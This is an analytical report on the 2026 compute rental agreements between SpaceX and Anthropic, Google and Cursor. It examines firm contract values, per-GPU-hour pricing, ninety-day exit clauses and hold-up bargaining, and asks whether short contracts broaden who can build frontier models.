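Published exit dates for the October agreements differ by about a month. Cape Fear Advisors lists early April and the end of May 2027, while Infobae lists the end of April and the end of June. Both assume that nobody can give notice until the non-cancelable period ends. The dates differ because Anthropic names only the month in which each period ends, and Cape Fear counts from the start of that month while Infobae counts from the last day.

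On a looser reading, a party may give notice during the non-cancelable period, to take effect when that period ends, so the agreements could end in January and March 2027. Anthropic's wording is that either party may cancel "following" these periods on 90 days' notice, which fits the stricter reading better but doesn't rule out the looser one. The table shows both readings, with no termination fee.

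| Terms | Headline total | Firm value, if notice must wait | Firm value, if notice can come earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May filing | $43.75–46.25 billion | $1.25–3.75 billion | The same |
| June prospectus | $43.75–46.25 billion | $5–7.5 billion | $1.25–3.75 billion |
| October prospectus | Up to $120.5 billion | $12.4–21.7 billion | $3.1–12.4 billion |

The May and June rows count payments from signing. In May SpaceX mentioned no fixed period, so a party could in principle have given notice on the first day and left after about three months. Under the June terms the minimum was about six months, made up of May and June at a reduced fee and four months at the full rate of $1.25 billion a month. The lower figure in each range counts the reduced fee as zero, and the higher one counts it as the full fee. Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, counted Anthropic's notice period from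 signing, which leaves out the three months that SpaceX added to its prospectus on 1 June.

The October row counts payments from 1 December 2026 and assumes that SpaceX delivers on time. Its range is wide because Anthropic gives the $3.1 billion as a total for all its agreements. Anthropic must pay for four months if nearly all of that money belongs to the agreement that can end first and that agreement's fixed period ends on 1 January. It must pay for seven months if nearly all of the money belongs to the agreement that is fixed until March and the fixed period ends on 31 March. If the money is split equally, the range narrows to $15.5–$18.6 billion.

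So the firm amount is roughly two and a half to three times what it was under the June terms. The firm share has changed less. In June, it was 11 to 16% of the headline total. The October ceiling includes whatever Anthropic paid during the ramp-up. Excluding those payments, the total is about $99 billion to $112 billion, of which 11 to 22% is firm. After both fixed periods end, the firm value will stay at about $9.3 billion, equal to three months' payments, until the agreements near their end.

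### Why SpaceX had capacity to rent

SpaceX described the deal in May as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. One explanation is weak demand for Grok. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, a financial data company, told Axios that Colossus 1 had capacity that "Grok's user base never grew into". Renting out the capacity also let SpaceX avoid a multibillion-dollar write-down on idle chips shortly before its listing.

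Axios also cites a report in The Information that SpaceX's AI business was using only 11% of its chips' potential. It isn't clear what this measures. It could mean that most chips were idle, which would support the weak-demand explanation. It could also mean that the chips ran at 11% of their peak speed, far below the usual utilization in training, which would point to inefficient software or hardware.

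A Bloomberg report of 12 June, cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), supports the second possibility. The report described delays when SpaceX tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away. Colossus 1 also had aging network equipment and several generations of Nvidia chips, whereas SpaceX's newer facilities have only Blackwell chips.

Both problems slow training much more than inference, because the chips in a training run have to stay synchronized. A signal takes about 80 microseconds to travel ten miles through optical fiber, but a few microseconds or less inside one building. In a mixed cluster, the faster chips wait for the slower ones unless engineers divide the work unevenly. The Deep Dive reports that Anthropic would use the capacity mainly to run inference for Claude subscribers. Colossus 1 may therefore have been worth more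 to Anthropic than to its owner.

Constantin's headline makes the stronger claim that SpaceX "couldn't make the data centre work for Grok". But the reported delays concern linking Colossus 1 to other sites, not training on it alone, and the February 2025 report of jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs suggests that large runs were possible there. By May 2026 SpaceX had moved its training to Colossus II.

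These reasons don't explain the later deals very well. Anthropic's GB200 chips at Colossus II were neither old nor spare, and SpaceX was still delivering the capacity covered by the October agreements when Anthropic described them. By then SpaceX was renting out new machines because customers would pay for them.

### The Google and Cursor agreements

Google signed its agreement on 5 June, and SpaceX disclosed it the same day, a week before its final prospectus. Google will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and supporting hardware, according to the filing text in robonomics's *SpaceX*. It pays a reduced fee before October. The full rate adds up to about $30.4 billion over 33 months.

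Google negotiated more protection against late delivery than SpaceX disclosed for Anthropic. SpaceX had until 30 September to provide the agreed 110,000 GPUs, followed by a one-month grace period. If it was still short, Google could terminate immediately or keep the GPUs it had at a proportionally lower fee, Virginia Business reports. For 88,000 GPUs, for example, Google would pay $736 million a month. Cape Fear Advisors infers from these dates that SpaceX hadn't yet installed the chips in June. It reasons that a provider with all the GPUs running would have charged the full rate immediately, since waiting until October meant giving up about $2.76 billion.

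Either party can end the Google agreement on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026. If notice can't be given until January, the contract lasts until at least 1 April 2027, and Google is committed to six full months of fees, or $5.5 billion (about 18% of the headline total), plus the fees before October. If the notice period can end on 31 December, the firm amount falls to about $2.8 billion.

Although Google designs its own AI chips and rents them to Anthropic, it called the SpaceX deal a short-term bridge to meet unexpectedly strong demand for its Gemini Enterprise agent platform, according to Particle News. Google reportedly owns around 6% of SpaceX, so it may recover a little of the rent as a shareholder. Robonomics estimates that Google and Anthropic together had rented about 205,000 of Colossus II's 550,000 GPUs (37%) after the June deal. The estimate counts Google's chips as part of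 the existing site, which conflicts with Cape Fear's inference.

SpaceX's other disclosed compute customer is Cursor, which makes AI coding software. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to give Cursor GPU capacity and work with it on models including Grok, and received an option to buy the company for shares worth $60 billion. If SpaceX gave up the option, or Cursor ended it because of a serious breach by SpaceX, SpaceX would owe Cursor $10 billion, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and $8.5 billion in deferred fees under the compute agreement, according to SpaceX's *S-1/A*. SpaceX has since signed a merger agreement with Cursor. SpaceX wrote in its June filings that it expected to sign more compute contracts like Anthropic's.

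### What Anthropic and Google pay per GPU-hour

Dividing the monthly fee by the number of GPUs and by the 730 hours in an average month gives an hourly price:

Anthropic, June terms: $1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 × 730) = $5.27

Google: $920 million ÷ (110,000 × 730) = $11.46

Google thus pays more than twice as much per GPU, but the chips are different. Most of Anthropic's were at Colossus 1, where many are older H100s and H200s. SpaceX didn't specify Google's chips, but they are probably Blackwells, like the rest of SpaceX's newer capacity. According to Nvidia's data sheets, a GB200 performs about 2.5 times as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100.

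Epoch AI's estimate that Colossus 1 is equivalent to 276,000 H100s allows a rough correction. If Anthropic's other 105,000 GPUs and all of Google's are GB200s or similar, Anthropic pays about $3.20 per H100-equivalent hour and Google about $4.60. This reduces the gap from 117% to about 44%.

Some of the remaining difference may reflect Colossus 1's flaws or Anthropic's rental of the whole site. Google's price is still high for the market. Nishball and colleagues put a one-year rental of the newer GB300 at $6.75 an hour in July 2026, about 40% below what Google agreed to pay in June. Google may have paid extra to get a very large block delivered within months and to be able to leave in the spring of 2027.

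The two companies have not disclosed a GPU count for the October agreements, so outsiders cannot calculate the hourly price per GPU. A payment of $3.1 billion a month would rent about 806,000 GPUs at Anthropic's June price, or about 371,000 at Google's price.

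## How much power does a ninety-day exit give each side?

A ninety-day exit favors whichever side can replace the other faster. For most of 2026 that was SpaceX, because large clusters were so scarce that a customer given notice might not have found another within ninety days. By late November the advantage depended more on the type of chip. Rents for small clusters were falling, and Anthropic was reportedly about to give up some of its older GPUs.

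### What a customer has to do in ninety days

A customer that receives notice has to find another cluster, sign for it, adapt its software, copy its files, and start up and test the new machines. Finding the capacity can take longer than the notice period. By March 2026, customers had booked all capacity due to come online before August or September, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Even 64 of Nvidia's older H100s or H200s were hard to find, and half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked had sold out.

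SpaceX later had the same trouble when it was the customer. On its October earnings call, Musk said the company had tried to move its own inference elsewhere and found nothing available, whether GB300s, TPUs, Trainiums or old H100s, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. Musk sells compute, so he benefits if investors think it is scarce, but his account is consistent with what SemiAnalysis found in the spring.

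If no existing cluster is free, the customer has to wait for a new one. The last three times in the table come from *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026).

| Example | Time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic gets all of Colossus 1, which was already running | Within a month, as announced |
| SpaceX supplies 110,000 GPUs to Google | 117 days from signing to the delivery deadline |
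| SpaceX builds Colossus 1 | 122 days |
| SpaceX builds 200 megawatts at Colossus II | Six months |
| SpaceX builds a 450–500 megawatt site called "MiniHard" | About five months from the start of vertical construction (estimate) |

Only the first of these fits into ninety days, and SpaceX builds unusually fast. It saved time at both Colossus sites by converting existing buildings. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues call its lead time of three to five months for a large cluster "unbeatable". Other large data centers can take years, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*.

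Signing can also be slow, because a customer with a deadline has a weak bargaining position. SemiAnalysis reports that providers in 2026 could ask for larger prepayments and longer terms. They could also choose start dates that suited their own inventory, so a customer that needs a cluster by April may be offered one in July.

The amount of software work depends on which chips the developer moves to. Moving from one Nvidia cluster to another mostly means adjusting to a different network and storage system. Moving to TPUs or Trainium is harder, because engineers have to rewrite and tune the low-level programs that carry out the model's calculations, then check that its answers haven't got worse. Anthropic already uses all three types of chip, so it has done much of this work. A developer that has only used Nvidia's chips would have to do all of it.

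A customer can easily copy its files to a new cluster while the old contract is still running. Model weights take minutes over a fast connection, and large training datasets take days. The new cluster then needs testing, which is harder, because a faulty cable or switch can hold up every chip in a training run. SpaceX charged Anthropic a reduced fee for two months while capacity came online, which suggests that a handover of this size takes weeks even when many of the machines are already running.

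If SpaceX ended the contract, Anthropic would have to replace capacity that costs it $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. By comparison, it expects to pay about $45.8 billion, or $3.8 billion a month, under its longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Another $213.8 billion of its commitments depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or can be terminated. Only $4.3 billion of that is due by the end of September 2027. SpaceX could give notice in January, months before most of this other capacity arrives.

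### Why inference is easier to move than a training run

A developer can replace inference capacity in parts. If replacing a cluster takes six months and one-sixth of the capacity arrives at the end of each month, the developer's total shortfall is 3.5 cluster-months of compute. A training run that needs the whole cluster would have to wait the full six months.

The developer can also ration its remaining computing capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic used Colossus 1 to raise the limits on its coding tool, end peak-hour throttling for Pro and Max subscribers, and allow developers more requests to its Opus models. If Anthropic lost the site, it could reverse these changes and keep Claude running, though some customers would leave.

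It could also take compute away from research, since serving customers makes up less than half of its compute spending. If it protected its paying customers first, much of the damage from losing SpaceX would come later, as delays to new models.

A developer that loses its cluster partway through a training run loses time but keeps most of the completed work, because engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the other data needed to resume. A run with less than ninety days left can finish during the notice period. That may cover many runs, since Colossus 1 could in theory do 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 days.

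A run that hasn't started is at greater risk. The developer may have to delay it while looking for another large linked cluster, and few providers rent those for short periods. According to SemiAnalysis, clusters of 50 to 100 megawatts (roughly 24,000 to 48,000 GB300s) mostly go to AI labs on four- or five-year contracts. A developer that needs a cluster for only several months would be competing with customers willing to commit for far longer.

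### How quickly SpaceX could find another customer

SpaceX claimed in its June letter to the SEC, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, that Anthropic's capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". The notice period also helps SpaceX, because it can look for a new customer for ninety days while the old one is still paying. The machines may then stand idle only while staff wipe the old customer's data and set up the network for the next one.

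Prices for most of 2026 support the claim. The one-year H100 prices below come from SemiAnalysis. The spring B200 and H200 prices come from the investor Tunguz, who used an index from the data company Ornn. The November price comes from Ornn data in 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026).

| Date | Chip | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | H100, one-year contract | $1.70 |
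| March 2026 | H100, one-year contract | $2.35 |
| Early March 2026 | B200 | $2.31 |
| Six weeks later | B200 | $4.95 |
| Six weeks later | H200 | About $3.15 |
| 24 November 2026 | H200 | $6.53 |

The B200 price more than doubled in six weeks, about half of a ninety-day notice period, so a customer that received notice in early March would have faced a much more expensive market by mid-April. Musk said in October that SpaceX could rent out its compute "several times over" and that its contracts were renewing at higher prices, Asianet Newsable reports.

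### Rent cuts and the returned H200s

In late November, SemiAnalysis sent its institutional clients a note that seemed to contradict him. According to *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (Sen, 2026), SpaceX had cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips by 20–35%, from about $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12. Anthropic had also declined to renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them to other customers at around $5.

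The evidence for both claims is thin. 自由時報 reports that SemiAnalysis hasn't published the note, that neither company has confirmed it, and that Anthropic's reasons are unclear. News reports also disagree about how definite the note was. Sen writes that Anthropic "will not renew", while CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) says only that it may not renew after mid-2027.

Even if the note is right, the price cut is weak evidence that SpaceX would struggle to replace Anthropic. CafeF reports that the cut applies to short-term offers for small clusters, and cites New Street Research's view that SpaceX was only bringing small customers' prices closer to what large customers already paid. Google's June contract fits this explanation, since it works out at $11.46 per GPU-hour, which is inside the new range.

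Musk said on 28 November that rents were rising markedly for large, well-connected clusters and falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs, according to Investing.com's *Musk: Mietpreise für große KI-Chip-Cluster steigen kräftig*. Outsiders can't easily check the claim about large clusters, because companies negotiate the largest deals in private. SemiAnalysis reported that contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall ever for many contracts, but said this didn't reflect weak demand.

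The returned H200s are a better test of SpaceX's claim to the SEC, since they are part of what Anthropic was renting. SpaceX is asking $5, 23% less than the market price on 24 November, so it seems to want a quick deal. The market price had fallen about 16% from its November peak but was still roughly twice the April price, which makes a glut seem unlikely.

SpaceX may not lose money on the change of customer. Under the June terms, Anthropic paid about $3.20 per H100-equivalent hour, and an H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 but more memory. SpaceX could therefore be getting more for these chips at $5 an hour than it got from Anthropic in June. The October terms may have set a higher price, but nobody outside the two companies knows the price per chip.

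SpaceX is reportedly offering the H200s for early 2027, but if neither side can give notice before January, the first agreement can't end until April. "Early 2027" may mean April, or the two companies may have agreed separately to release these chips sooner.

What holds for 50,000 GPUs may not hold for the whole relationship. Rented continuously at $5 an hour each, those GPUs would bring in about $2.2 billion a year. Anthropic's full fee is $37.2 billion a year, about twice the $18.7 billion that Cape Fear Advisors gives for SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Few companies could take over a contract of that size. SpaceX also plans to add around 10 gigawatts in 2027, so it will be looking for other customers at the same time.

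### Could SpaceX use the chips itself?

SpaceX's other option is to take the capacity back for Grok, which Musk says he wants to do. According to Investing.com, he told SemiAnalysis on X that SpaceX was desperately trying to rent inference capacity for Grok so that it could use all of Colossus II that it hadn't rented out for training.

This is hard to reconcile with the H200 offer. H200s are suitable for inference, so a company desperate for inference capacity could keep 50,000 of them instead of offering them to outside customers at a discount. The obvious explanation is that renting them out pays better. TechRadar's *'Sell compute because we can’t compete'*, citing the New York Times, reports that Musk has privately acknowledged that this is true of SpaceX's compute in general. The article's title is the name Musk reportedly gave an engineering team's group chat in August.

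SpaceX may also get less out of the chips than a competitor would. Bug's *SpaceX iznajmio Anthropicu cijeli Colossus 1* describes the 11% figure reported for SpaceX's use of Colossus as FLOP utilization and gives about 40% for competing labs. If that is right and still true, a cluster returned to SpaceX would do only about a quarter as much training work as it could for a competitor. SpaceX could use the capacity itself, as it told the SEC, but it would probably earn much less from it.

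In October SpaceX announced a finance lease of about $40 billion for GPUs and other equipment with an entity managed by Apollo, an investment firm, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000* (2026). The equipment is partly for existing and future cloud customers, who may be able to leave on ninety days' notice. SpaceX would presumably still owe the lease payments after they left.

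### The hold-up problem

Economists call this kind of dependence "hold-up" and have studied it since the 1970s. After two companies make a deal, one of them spends money or makes plans that are worth much less without the other. The other company can then demand better terms, because ending the deal would be expensive for the company that made those commitments.

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian described the problem in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (1978). In one of their examples, a publisher rents a printing press for $5,500 a day, and the next-best customer would pay only $3,500. Once the owner has installed the press, the publisher can get the owner to accept any rent just above $3,500. They call the $2,000 difference an appropriable quasi-rent, the part of an asset's earnings that depends on keeping one particular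 partner.

A press owner can also exploit a newspaper publisher, who has to print every day and may concede a great deal if the owner threatens to stop tonight. Klein and his co-authors used this to explain why newspaper publishers usually own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait, usually don't. An AI developer running inference is in a similar position to the newspaper publisher, because users it can't serve today may leave for good.

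Before signing a contract, a customer can choose between many suppliers. Afterwards, each side is partly stuck with the other, and the more specialized their investments are, the more stuck they are. Oliver Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation". Nvidia GPUs aren't very specialized, since almost any developer can use them. A customer renting them is stuck mainly because a replacement cluster, which would work just as well, won't be ready for months.

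No contract can cover every situation. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that the owner of an asset has the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The owner therefore bargains from a stronger position, and the other side invests less in the relationship because it expects to lose part of the benefit. SpaceX owns the chips, so the theory predicts that Anthropic will avoid designing software specially for Colossus and will try to control more of its own hardware. Anthropic's direct chip leases fit the second prediction, although it also had other reasons for them.

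The usual remedy is a long contract that fixes the price before either side becomes dependent. But once the non-cancelable periods in SpaceX's deal with Anthropic end, either side can reopen the price at any time by threatening to leave.

### The same clause in a shortage and in a glut

How much a threat is worth depends on what leaving would cost each side. For the twelve months after the notice period, assuming the contract would otherwise have continued, the two losses are:

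customer's loss = G × V + (12 − G) × (P − R) + M

provider's loss = I × (R − C) + (12 − I) × (R − P)

G is the number of months the customer goes without a replacement, and V is its monthly profit from the cluster after rent. R is the old monthly rent and P is the current market rent. M is the cost of moving. I is the number of months the cluster stands idle, and C is what the provider saves each month by not running it, mainly on electricity. A negative loss means the company gains from the exit.

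Suppose a developer rents 100,000 GPUs for $400 million a month, or about $5.50 per GPU-hour. It makes $400 million a month in profit from them after rent, and moving would cost it $100 million. The provider saves $20 million a month when the cluster is idle. These figures and the market conditions in the table are invented.

| | Shortage | Glut |
|---|---|---|
| Market rent for a similar cluster (P) | $600 million a month | $250 million a month |
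| Months the customer goes without (G) | 6 | 0 |
| Months the cluster stands idle (I) | 1 | 6 |
| Customer's result | Loses $3.7 billion | Gains $1.7 billion |
| Provider's result | Gains $1.82 billion | Loses $3.18 billion |
| New rent that both would prefer to an exit | $552–708 million a month | $135–258 million a month |

If the provider leaves during the shortage, the customer loses $2.4 billion in profit while it has no cluster, then pays $1.2 billion in extra rent and $0.1 billion to move. The provider gives up $380 million during one idle month but collects an extra $2.2 billion from the next customer. The provider can therefore credibly threaten to leave, and the customer will pay up to $308 million more each month to keep the contract.

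Up to $600 million, the customer is only paying what others would now pay for the chips. The last $108 million of that increase is hold-up, which the provider can charge only because the customer can't move in time.

In the glut, the customer has a new cluster ready on the day the old contract ends and pays $150 million less for it each month than it paid for the old one. The provider could lose $3.18 billion, so it would accept a rent far below the new market price to keep the customer. The contract is the same in both cases. If neither side had been able to leave, the rent would have stayed at $400 million.

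A customer that runs only inference is slightly better off during the shortage. If the replacement capacity arrives in six monthly parts, G is effectively 3.5 instead of 6. This reduces the customer's loss to $3.2 billion and the most it would pay from $708 million to about $667 million a month.

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya has suggested that if compute became even scarcer, SpaceX could give Anthropic ninety days' notice and then charge two or three times as much, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic e SpaceX* (2026). With the invented figures above, a customer would rather leave than pay double, but this depends heavily on the customer's profit. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that a leading developer can earn over $100 billion a year in inference revenue per gigawatt of GB300s. By their conversion, 100,000 GPUs would bring in about $1.8 billion a month, leaving a profit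 of around $1.4 billion after rent. A customer making that much would lose about $9.9 billion by leaving, slightly more than the extra $9.6 billion it would pay if its rent tripled for a year.

For most purposes, that estimate is an upper limit. It comes from a simulation and assumes the developer can sell everything the cluster produces at list prices. Anthropic also rents many older chips that earn less. Still, the estimate shows why a developer might accept a rent increase that looks far too high given the cost of the hardware.

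SpaceX has bet that the compute shortage will continue. Musk prefers short contracts at close to the current market price because he expects the value of compute to rise, according to Asianet Newsable. If he is wrong, Anthropic can use the same exit clause to ask for a discount. SpaceX could even ask more for the large Blackwell clusters while Anthropic returns its H200s or bargains their price down.

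### Taking compute back for reasons other than money

A company can use an exit right for any reason, and Musk has already named one. Shortly after the deal was announced in May, he wrote that SpaceX reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026), who quotes the full post in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm and called this "a new form of supply chain risk" for Anthropic.

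The contract may not contain any such clause. *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the clause wasn't in the announcement and that it was unclear whether it was in the agreement. *Musk once called Anthropic 'evil'* (Hajdari) notes that Musk gave no threshold for harm. SpaceX's description of the terms in its prospectus mentions only the ninety-day exit.

Once the non-cancelable periods end, SpaceX mostly won't need a special clause about harm to end the contract. It can give notice without stating a reason, whether because it thinks Claude is dangerous, because it wants to slow down a competitor, or because Musk has changed his mind about Anthropic again. Courts generally enforce such rights between large companies, although some require a party to act in good faith. A clause about harm would restrict SpaceX more, because Anthropic could argue in court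 that no harm had occurred.

A harm clause would still be useful in two situations. The first is before January and March 2027, when SpaceX can't use the ninety-day exit and would need another contractual right to take the compute back. The second is if a model were already causing serious harm. Ninety days would then be far too long, because Anthropic could keep running the model on the same chips, or train a new one, throughout the notice period. To stop this sooner, SpaceX would need a right to suspend service immediately, which providers commonly have for misuse by customers.

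The convenience clause gives SpaceX wide discretion but doesn't let it act quickly, so the clause is more useful for pressuring a competitor over several months than for responding to an emergency.

Anthropic may have reasons to leave that are unrelated to price. Willison points out that the operators of Colossus 1 initially ran its gas turbines without Clean Air Act permits, and he cites reports linking the site to more hospital admissions. If the association became embarrassing enough, Anthropic could end the contract without proving that SpaceX had done anything wrong.

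### What holds each side back

SpaceX would lose a lot of money if it removed Anthropic for political reasons and left the chips unused. Antoine Chkaiban of New Street Research told Roytburg that Musk is "not going to want multiple billions of dollars of GPUs sitting idle". But during a shortage, SpaceX could rent the chips to another customer and still make a profit.

Reputation may be a stronger restraint. Klein and his co-authors argued that companies often behave well even when the law doesn't require it, because they would otherwise lose future business. In the shortage example, raising the rent from the market price to the maximum earns the provider an extra $108 million a month. Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month and can also leave on ninety days' notice. If a harsh demand on Anthropic frightened Google into leaving, and SpaceX couldn't quickly replace it, SpaceX would lose far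 more than it had gained.

Musk seems aware of this. In the May post where he said SpaceX might need the compute back, he also promised that it wouldn't leave Anthropic "hanging" and would provide "a reasonable off-ramp", according to *How long is Anthropic's lease with SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic probably couldn't enforce the promise, but other customers would notice if he broke it.

How reassuring this is depends on how predictable Musk is. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management told Roytburg in May that there was an 80% chance the deal would still exist in two years. He attributed the remaining risk to Musk's history of changing his mind, and said the person in charge of the provision mattered more than its wording.

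Anthropic's main protection is having other suppliers, so losing SpaceX wouldn't shut Claude down. It can also search more of the market for a replacement because it can use TPUs and Trainium as well as Nvidia's chips. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google Cloud AI, told Roytburg that labs like Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead and work on using their compute more efficiently.

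But other suppliers can only help if they have capacity to spare. In a general shortage, every type of chip can sell out at once, as Musk said SpaceX found in October. Some of Anthropic's suppliers also compete with it, so they too could have reasons not to help. Keeping spare capacity would solve the problem, but at 2026 prices a 100,000-GPU cluster would cost billions of dollars a year.

A week after dismissing the report that Anthropic would leave by mid-2027, Musk said Anthropic had told him it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). Anthropic has not announced any agreement for the extra capacity. Talk of leaving would help Anthropic in price negotiations, and talk of strong demand would help SpaceX, so neither is good evidence of what will happen.

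## Do short contracts let more companies build frontier models?

So far, short contracts have mostly moved compute between companies that already build frontier models. SpaceX has disclosed three compute customers. Two, Anthropic and Google, were already among the three largest users of AI chips, and SpaceX has agreed to buy the third customer, Cursor. Short contracts could still help a smaller developer by reducing the amount it has to commit to spending. But in 2026 few providers offered them to smaller customers, and those that did charged a lot.

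### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to its *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone holds around a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, mostly in TPUs. These shares measure ownership, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips that a developer rents from a cloud company as the cloud company's.

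Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates AI chip use instead. The figures below are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Owned by Google |
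| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Mostly owned by Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly owned |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million. The world total is less certain, because chips take months to start operating after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively puts it at 16 million if the delay is one quarter and 12 million if it is two. The five developers used about 38% of operating compute if the delay is one quarter and 51% if it is two. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, openly available models, and systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

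Ownership figures show who could cut off access to compute, while usage figures show who has enough of it to build a frontier model. OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in the ownership figures, but they used about 18% of the world's operating compute at the end of 2025. Google owns much more compute than DeepMind uses, because Google also rents chips to outsiders and uses them for its other products.

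The Colossus 1 deal moved compute from SpaceXAI, the smallest user among the five developers, to Anthropic, which used nearly twice as much. If the transfer had happened on the last day of 2025, SpaceXAI's use would have fallen from about 615,000 H100-equivalents to 339,000, and Anthropic's would have risen to about 1.47 million. The top three developers' share of the compute used by all five would have risen from 74% to 78%.

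Even figures for the compute a developer uses can overstate how much it controls. Some developers' models are run by cloud companies for the cloud companies' own customers, and the developer may be unable to move the chips involved to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* says that how this compute is counted may change the estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic by around 10–25%.

### How short terms could widen access

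A new developer that wants to do one training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 69 million GPU-hours on H100s at 40% utilization, or roughly 32,000 H100s for ninety days. At SemiAnalysis' March 2026 price of $2.35 an hour, that would cost about $163 million. If every provider required a five-year contract, the developer would have to pay for the same chips for twenty times as long, and would owe about $1.65 billion even at half the hourly price. Some investors who would fund the ninety-day contract would not fund the five-year one.

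A short contract also makes it easier for a company to survive a fall in sales. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) describes how exposed Anthropic is to such a fall. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay for what they use, and many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. It had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come in June, and at least $475 billion in cloud commitments in October. A startup would find it even harder to predict its sales years ahead.

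Smaller companies want short contracts. Nishball and colleagues report that venture-backed startups look for large clusters on short terms so they can reach their next funding round and then rent more. Companies that run models for others are even more cautious, and would rather go without the compute than sign for longer than a year.

Short contracts can also put idle chips to use. Under a long take-or-pay contract that bars transfer, a customer that has rented too much keeps paying, and nobody else can use the spare machines. If the customer can leave, the provider can rent them to someone else. An owner can also rent out spare machines, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1 capacity it didn't need for Grok.

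Nvidia has a commercial reason to help smaller customers, because the hyperscalers are developing their own chips and it wants more buyers. According to Nishball and colleagues, one aim of its income guarantees is to make rentals of less than a year available. In their model, a neocloud that has the guarantee and rents for a year or less earns an annual return of 25.4%. If it can't find customers and has to use the guarantee, it earns nothing or makes a small loss, so the provider still has to believe that demand will last.

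### Why access has stayed narrow

A ninety-day exit reduces a customer's total commitment but not its monthly bill. Google would have paid at least $2.8 billion even if it left SpaceX at the first opportunity. Few other companies could pay on this scale. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by 30 June 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. The sale would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees, enough to pay SpaceX's full monthly fee for 18 to 20 months.

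Smaller clusters are more affordable, but the customer may have to pay in advance. At $6.75 an hour each, 10,000 GB300s cost about $591 million a year. If the provider demands the full year's payment upfront, the customer needs more cash at the start than it would under a five-year contract billed monthly. The provider can then build the cluster without spending its own money. Nishball and colleagues say startups have responded by taking longer contracts than they wanted, renting fewer or different GPUs, and accepting start dates far in the future.

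The higher hourly price of short rentals matters most to developers that expect to train models for years. SpaceX reportedly charges $10–12 for small Blackwell clusters, compared with about $4.00 for a six-year GB300 contract. At those prices, the short rental costs less in total only if the customer needs the chips for less than about two years. A developer that expects to need them for longer pays a large premium for the option to stop renting early.

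One training run is also only part of the cost of a frontier model. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The $163 million run above would therefore require research that costs more than the run itself and probably takes well over ninety days.

Training runs can also fail. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, Anthropic warns investors that a run may take weeks or months and that there is "no guarantee that any given training run will succeed". If a provider gives ninety days' notice on the day a sixty-day run starts, and the run fails on day fifty, the developer has only forty days left, too few to repeat it. A developer with other clusters can move the second attempt to one of them, but a new developer may have only one cluster.

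Anthropic uses its short contracts in addition to long ones. The SpaceX ceiling of $120.5 billion is about a quarter of the cloud commitments that Kahn counts. Anthropic is therefore weak evidence that a company could build a frontier model on short contracts alone.

Cursor, the closest SpaceX has to a small customer, got access to a large cluster and is now giving up its independence. This is only one case, and Cursor may have wanted to sell anyway, but the case isn't an example of a new competitor growing on rented chips.

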